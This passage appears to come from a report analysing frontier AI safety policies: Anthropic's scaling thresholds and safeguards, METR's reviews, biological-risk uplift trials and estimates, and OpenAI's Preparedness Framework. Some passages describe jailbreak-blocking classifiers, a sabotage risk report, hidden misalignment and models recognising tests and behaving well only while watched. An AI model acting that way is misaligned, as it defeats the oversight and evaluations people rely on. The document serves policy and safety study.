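To apply such a buffer, testers need to know how fast dangerous abilities grow with effective compute. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict this confidently, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It admitted that some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's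 performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Omissions like these make a model look weaker than it is, so any buffer is smaller in practice than the test results suggest.

Anthropic could not use past cases to check whether six was too small or too large, as toxicologists can with an uncertainty factor, because it had no set of cases that included models known to be dangerous. A buffer in effective compute also misses improvements that developers make after training, such as better tools. Anthropic's policy dealt with those by requiring new tests after a fixed number of months.

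Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 and instead required its staff to make "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". If they couldn't, the stricter safeguards would apply. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release a model with ordinary safeguards, but it left them to judge what counted as "sufficiently far".

### Why Anthropic couldn't rule out the threshold

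The relevant threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic had judged that its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it, although that model had improved somewhat on test tasks related to biological weapons.

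Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It was stronger on tasks about acquiring a virus and better at using tools, and its behaviour worried the experts who probed it for dangerous knowledge. Some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any other model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved less and didn't come close to the threshold.

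These comparisons showed that Anthropic could no longer reuse its argument for Claude Sonnet 3.7. They didn't show whether the new model had crossed the threshold, because the tasks were stand-ins for making a weapon, and a model can be much better than its predecessor but still below the threshold. Anthropic said that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Waiting for an answer would have meant delaying the release.

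Anthropic called its decision precautionary and said its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But according to its announcement, the policy required the higher standard for any model that Anthropic hadn't determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. The company had made its real choice earlier, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model whether or not the tests called for them. The safeguards were therefore ready at launch.

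The policy also required Anthropic to show that Claude Opus 4 didn't need the next level up, ASL-4. In March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold beyond ASL-3 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop such weapons. This threshold is much higher than the one for helping someone with an undergraduate degree, so a developer could be unsure whether a model has reached the lower threshold and still be confident that it hasn't reached the higher one. Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 but didn't include the evidence in the announcement.

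### What the safeguards did

The main addition was a set of "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of harmful answers as they appear. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless uses and had a model generate examples of each. The classifiers were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic was less concerned about single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, because its advisers thought someone making a weapon would need help over a long period.

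Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, ran slower checks on past conversations, and planned to fix new weaknesses within days or weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. The classifiers moderately increased the computing needed and sometimes blocked harmless questions. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, a narrower scope than that of the threshold that triggered them.

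The other half of the standard was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure systems. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and an intruder could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 days, giving defenders time to notice.

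Anthropic first applied the security standard and narrowed it in the same month. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective on 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a jailbreak more likely to lead to this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is plausible, but a standard constrains a company less than it appears to if the company can change it just before it takes effect.

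### Whether Anthropic ever removed the protections

Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 and might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It kept the protections. By February 2026, newer models were passing most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly. In July, the company committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, which it had first introduced provisionally for Claude Opus 4.

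Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded the verdict it had published in February. The gap did not result from a decision, based on a new test of the models' abilities, that the contractors' chats were safe enough to exempt. A developer that applies safeguards by default still has to check that they are running.

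### Judging whether a model could do AI research

The second threshold that became hard to rule out concerned AI research. If models can do the work of AI researchers, they may speed up the development of more capable models so much that nobody can assess the risks in time. Anthropic added this threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower one, "AI R&D-4", if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them.

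On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. It said that it was becoming harder to rule the threshold out confidently and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the risk that the model might secretly undermine Anthropic's work. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such reports for every later model that was clearly more capable. As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic did in advance much of what the threshold would have required. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the report.

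The assessments were subjective because models were getting top marks on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. In its first Risk Report, also published in February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer employees could choose was that this was unlikely, meaning a chance below 50%.

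Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

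The survey couldn't have supported a conclusion of very low risk even if all 16 respondents had agreed from the start, because an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Anthropic named ASL-4 in the title, told staff in the opening that it would use the results to rule that level in or out, and, in the heading above the key question, referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on programmers had also made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI helps them.

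A more basic problem with the follow-up was that Anthropic checked only the high answers, so its corrections could only lower the result. If some people misread a question, some of the low answers will be mistakes too. In the nuclear industry's earthquake studies, by contrast, facilitators question every expert. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's conversations and found no sign of strong pressure on the five.

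METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic first published. It also objected that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation, because progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

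### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for all developers, and said it couldn't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

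In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models did too well on quick tests to support a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter either.

Precaution solved this problem within Anthropic but made it hard to persuade others. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to convince other companies and governments to act. But it had applied the safeguards because it lacked evidence of safety, so it had no strong evidence of danger to present. A rival or legislator who assumes that models are safe until someone shows otherwise has no reason to act because Anthropic couldn't rule out danger.

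Anthropic's other reasons were about feasibility. It had met the ASL-3 standard on its own at a reasonable cost, but doubted it could do the same at higher levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Governments had also been slow to act. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

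Anthropic also argued that the total risk from all developers is what matters. If a careful company stops while others go on, the least careful ones determine the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for. But any company with a less careful rival can use the same argument to continue. As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic must also say openly if the total risk from the industry is high.

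Some of Anthropic's promises now depend on what its rivals are doing. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that nobody else will soon build a comparable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know whether such a condition holds and will have to use its judgement. This creates another zone of ambiguity, because the company has to assess its competitors' unreleased models as well as its own.

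### Risk Reports, outside review and later revisions

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. For future capability levels, Anthropic found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and preferred to specify what a developer should have to argue.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument. Anthropic defends eight claims to show that models won't cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. Another is that they are very unlikely to have serious hidden misalignment, meaning goals that Anthropic didn't intend and hasn't noticed. If a model did have such goals, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm.

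These claims could fail together. If a model can recognise tests and behave well during them, the evidence that it can't act in secret and the evidence about its goals both become less reliable. Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the report's limitations.

An outside organisation must review a Risk Report when Anthropic's models have crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the conclusions. Until both conditions apply, review is mostly voluntary. In a required review, the reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. METR's review of the February report was a pilot, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

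Anthropic revised the policy four times in the following five months, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified that the AI research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers; confirmed that Anthropic may pause development at any time |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
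| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefined the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose where it redacts a public Risk Report |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a given period would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double speed.

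Anthropic compares the speed of progress with what it has observed, and would expect, without significant help from AI. But AI could double the speed of progress without meeting this definition. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace, AI tools that restored the old pace would have doubled the speed, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic drew it while its models were approaching the threshold, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize".

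### The argument over the looser commitment

People who wanted a binding policy could cite Anthropic's experience. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the original idea with METR in 2023, gives its first goal as making developers "move with urgency" on reducing risks. A company that can't launch a model without certain safeguards has a strong reason to build them. Anthropic agrees that this happened with ASL-3 and that its classifiers improved because the policy required them. The new safety goals in its published roadmap are "not hard commitments", so a team that misses one has to explain why but doesn't have to delay a launch.

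The research centre GovAI thought that being honest about constraints was better, on balance, than keeping commitments a company won't follow. Such commitments give false comfort, and outsiders may rely on them when making plans. GovAI valued the greater openness but noted that it still depended largely on what Anthropic reported about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting anything in their place.

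In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, the blogger thezvi liked that Anthropic estimated both the total risk from its models and the risk they added to what other companies' models already posed. But he complained that Anthropic several times conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main risks.

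The defence of version 3.0 is strongest for safeguards that no company could provide alone, and weaker for the rest. ASL-3 shows that Anthropic could keep a demanding promise when the technology was achievable. It could have made more binding promises of that kind while admitting that it couldn't guarantee protection against the most capable states. Anthropic kept a firm commitment to its existing ASL-3 protections, but above that level it mostly replaced requirements with plans, even for some measures that seem to be within its control, such as keeping central records of its AI development.

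### A threshold met by expectation

By August 2026 Anthropic still considered the AI research threshold unmet, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

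According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of about 76-fold where the threshold is 81-fold, a difference that is probably too small to measure. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its investigation, disagreed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already passed it.

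Outsiders couldn't easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to withhold information that could help competitors speed up. That may be true, but evidence of whether AI is accelerating research is also likely to be commercially valuable, so the conflict between disclosure and commercial secrecy will keep arising.

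Anthropic changed its position in documents for investors. In an amended prospectus on 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The last two conclusions are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

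Companies have good reason to act on forecasts. As Anthropic noted, much of the evidence on acceleration arrives late, and a company that waits for a clear trend in its models' performance will learn about the research behind them only after it is done. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

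Anthropic's policy specified which safeguards to apply to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, even though the company had made no finding about the model. When it did have a finding, in November 2026, fewer consequences followed automatically. Future Risk Reports with important redactions will need outside review. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Beyond these measures, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

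## Tailored estimates of AI-assisted biological risk

When Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its rules didn't require it to estimate how likely an attack was or how many people it might kill. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers tried to make such estimates for biological attacks. They tested novices in a laboratory, surveyed experts, and borrowed calculation methods from nuclear engineering and other industries.

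### From a model's abilities to expected deaths

A simple estimate has four parts: the number of people who try to cause an epidemic each year (N), the share who would succeed without AI (p), the factor by which an AI model multiplies their chance of success (u), and the average number of deaths from a successful attack (H). The deaths that the model adds each year are then

N × p × (u − 1) × H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people attempt a biological attack each year, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, the model triples that chance, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year without the model and 300 with it, so the model adds 200. Even with the model, the yearly chance of a successful attack is only about 3 in 1,000, so in almost every year nobody dies.

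Now suppose that three of the four numbers could each be ten times too high or too low:

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts each year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Share who succeed without AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase from the AI model | 3 times | 3 times | 3 times |
| Deaths from a successful attack | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deaths the model adds each year | 0.2 | 200 | 200,000 |

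The highest answer is a million times the lowest. The realistic range is narrower, because the three numbers are unlikely to all be wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction. If each tenfold range is a 90% interval from a lognormal distribution and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the result extends a factor of 10^√3, or about 54, either side of the central estimate of 200, from about 4 deaths a year to about 11,000. The mean is about 3,800, far above the central estimate, as with Finkel's chemicals.

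Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through a longer version of this chain for attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus. He divided the population into biology PhDs with laboratory experience, other people with science and technology degrees, and everyone else. For each group he estimated how many people could do the laboratory work, how many would be stopped and how many would try. He then estimated how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people it would kill. Grouping people this way avoids assuming that people with the skill to attack are as likely to try as anyone else.

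Righetti compared the present with a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. In his model, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody adds new safeguards.

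His 90% ranges, 0.02–1.4% for the present and 0.15–13% for the future with AI, are wide and overlap. But much of the uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how many people want to start an epidemic, affects both estimates equally and mostly cancels out in the comparison, as it does when comparing a nuclear plant's risk before and after a change. The sevenfold increase is therefore probably more reliable than either probability. Deciding how much to spend on safeguards still requires an estimate of the risk itself, since a negligible risk may remain negligible after a sevenfold increase.

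### Written tests and written plans

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps comes from written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found that leading models exceeded a PhD-level baseline by up to 60% on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry.

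A model's test score doesn't show how much more it helps a person than an internet search would. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology questions and computer-based tasks to 57 people with little experience of the subject. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

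The AI models often did better on their own than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have. An attacker with more practice using the models might get more help than the study measured.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) tested whether AI improves written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, gave some non-experts an AI model and others an ordinary search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. They sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological weapons. Even if AI helps people write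 expert-quality instructions, it adds little if they can write a similar plan with a search engine.

Other work has found a larger advantage. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But a novice who can write a feasible protocol may not be able to carry it out.

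### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of practical skill, a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus. The researchers assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

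Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had chosen in advance.

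The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The results also can't be used directly as success rates in a risk model. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so a novice working alone would face more obstacles. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People with more time and more skill at using AI might have gained more from it.

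### Why the result settles little about newer models

Some people took the result as evidence that biology depends on hands-on skill a chatbot can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different explanation for some of the failures. They and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and RAND went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer.

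The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that many had later used the wrong materials, and that only 29 had used the right materials and a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. This shows that bad advice from the AI models contributed to the failures. It doesn't show that better advice would have doubled everyone's success rate, because the people who got that far may have been more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes.

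*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) makes the related argument that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Inexperience may still be a real obstacle, but the 2025 trial can't show how large an obstacle it is for someone using a model that gives better advice.

A short calculation shows how little the result should change anyone's mind about newer models. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that the 2025 models doubled a novice's odds of success and a 70% chance that they made no difference. If they doubled the odds, the trial had a 64% chance of missing the effect. If they made no difference, it had about a 95% chance of finding nothing. After a trial that finds no significant effect, the chance that the models help is

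(0.3 × 0.64) ÷ (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.22

so it falls only from 30% to 22%. Suppose also that newer models have a 95% chance of helping if the old ones did, and a 40% chance if they didn't. Then the trial lowers the chance that the newer models help from about 57% to 52%.

Researchers can't easily solve this problem by working faster. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, METR reports, and companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. The laboratory phase alone took eight weeks. Companies usually allow days or weeks for testing before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says its testers received OpenAI's new model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the testers received it.

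In METR's post, a researcher who worked on the trial proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product launches. Companies would still use quick tests for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. Adding another AI model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. The researcher also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to build.

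The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a problem, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Even a reversible release is risky if the possible harm between trials is severe enough.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys can cover parts of the chain that researchers can't test, such as how many people would try. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out. Thirty were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

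The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts in virology can predict what novices can do.

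Parry and colleagues, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, also asked for estimates of the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Because the top of that range is 200 times the bottom, the choice of pooling rule matters as much here as it did for earthquakes.

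After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates also moved closer together, although people had seen one another's forecasts by then, which could have increased agreement without improving accuracy.

They expected later trials to find only slightly higher success rates with AI (medians of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030). They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their evidence about the models' mistakes.

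The survey also asked how forecasters would react to a trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If all the original risk came from people whose chance of success had risen fivefold, the estimate would have risen to 1.5%. The smaller increase is consistent with only about a third of the original risk coming from such people. The forecast also covered risks such as laboratory accidents, which don't depend on how much AI helps novices. When the success rate with AI was 50%, the median rose to 1.3%, which again implies a share of about a third.

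The institute's earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, polled 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The experts' median risk estimate rose fivefold when they assumed that AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

| Source | Event | Yearly chance at baseline | Yearly chance if AI gives more help |
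|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by one person or a very small group | 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 | 0.3% (middle half 0.005–1%) | 0.7% if a trial finds a fivefold effect |

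The four medians are close but not independent. Righetti drew on forecasting data, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with his survey. His reviewers were commenting on his report, so his figures may have influenced theirs.

### Breaking a risk into steps

Righetti's reviewers estimated both the steps in his model and the overall risk. Structured elicitation usually concentrates on the steps, and each expert gives a best guess and a range for each one, much as the earthquake panels did. Experts are more likely to interpret narrow questions the same way, and their answers show where they disagree. But they can agree on each step and still reject the total because they think the organisers left something out or combined the steps wrongly. Asking for the overall risk as well can reveal that disagreement.

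Analysts can connect the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities leading into it. The calculation about old and new models is a very small network linking the old models' usefulness, the trial's result and the new models' usefulness. When new evidence arrives, a computer updates every probability that depends on it.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose such networks for deciding when AI makes cyberattacks unacceptably dangerous. They use phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords or other information, to show how an analyst could combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences. They argue that the method is useful because it accepts different kinds of evidence and makes the uncertainty visible.

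Models of cyber risk are also easier to check than models of biological risk because cyberattacks happen regularly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. An analyst can compare a phishing model's predictions with thousands of real attempts. Biological attacks are so rare that a model of them could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without anyone noticing.

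In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose adapting the methods of probabilistic risk assessment, including the branching diagrams that Rasmussen's team used for reactors. The branches would represent steps towards an attack or accident. Touzet and colleagues agree with Koessler that capability is only a proxy for risk, and they complain that published estimates often ignore links between steps.

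Researchers who studied five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, found that all of them combined fixed safety requirements with probability estimates. They want the same for AI. In one arrangement they describe, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They concede that fixed guarantees are hard to give for AI because nobody fully understands how the models work inside.

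Intelligent attackers also make it harder to apply methods from reactor safety. An attacker who finds one route blocked can look for another, whereas a pump's failure rate doesn't change because engineers have reinforced the pipe next to it. Analysts therefore have to revise their probability estimates whenever defenders act.

### Whether the numbers are more than opinion

The main objection to these estimates is false precision, which also worried critics of the earthquake studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on the subject was at an early stage and often speculative. The trials have since improved the evidence on what novices can do, but not on how many people would try. Righetti assumes that, among people without science degrees who are able to make a virus, about one in 100 million would try in a given year. Laboratory experiments cannot check that number,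 and the final risk estimate is proportional to such guesses. He acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

Defenders of the estimates can reply that a default depends on a number too, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the risk that a model adds, and an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth its cost if the model adds more than

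$100 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.0002

or 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A company that goes without the safeguard because nobody has shown the model to be dangerous is acting as if the added risk were lower than that. One that applies it because nobody has shown the model to be safe is acting as if the risk were higher.

The reply is right that nobody can avoid the judgement, but the estimates still aren't accurate enough to settle the decision. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds about 0.85 percentage points to the risk, more than 40 times the break-even figure. One in four of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the entire risk of a human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, which is at most a quarter of the break-even figure. Both views are compatible with the results of the laboratory trial.

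Writing the numbers down lets people correct them one at a time. An analyst who had relied on the virologists' median of 30% for novices working without AI could replace it with 6.6% and recalculate. But the analyst would have no comparable way to correct the estimate of how many people would try.

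## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: acting before a threshold is shown to be crossed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose safeguards based on what a model can do, not on an estimate of how many deaths it might cause. Both companies have acted before anyone had shown that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI did so because it judged that it couldn't rule out the danger. Google DeepMind sets a lower threshold in advance and treats a model that reaches it as a warning.

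### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. Under the framework, OpenAI can finish building a High model under suitable security and add the remaining safeguards before release. For a Critical model, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified these when it published the framework in April 2025.

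In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

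OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on each model, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

### Biology: a precaution that became routine

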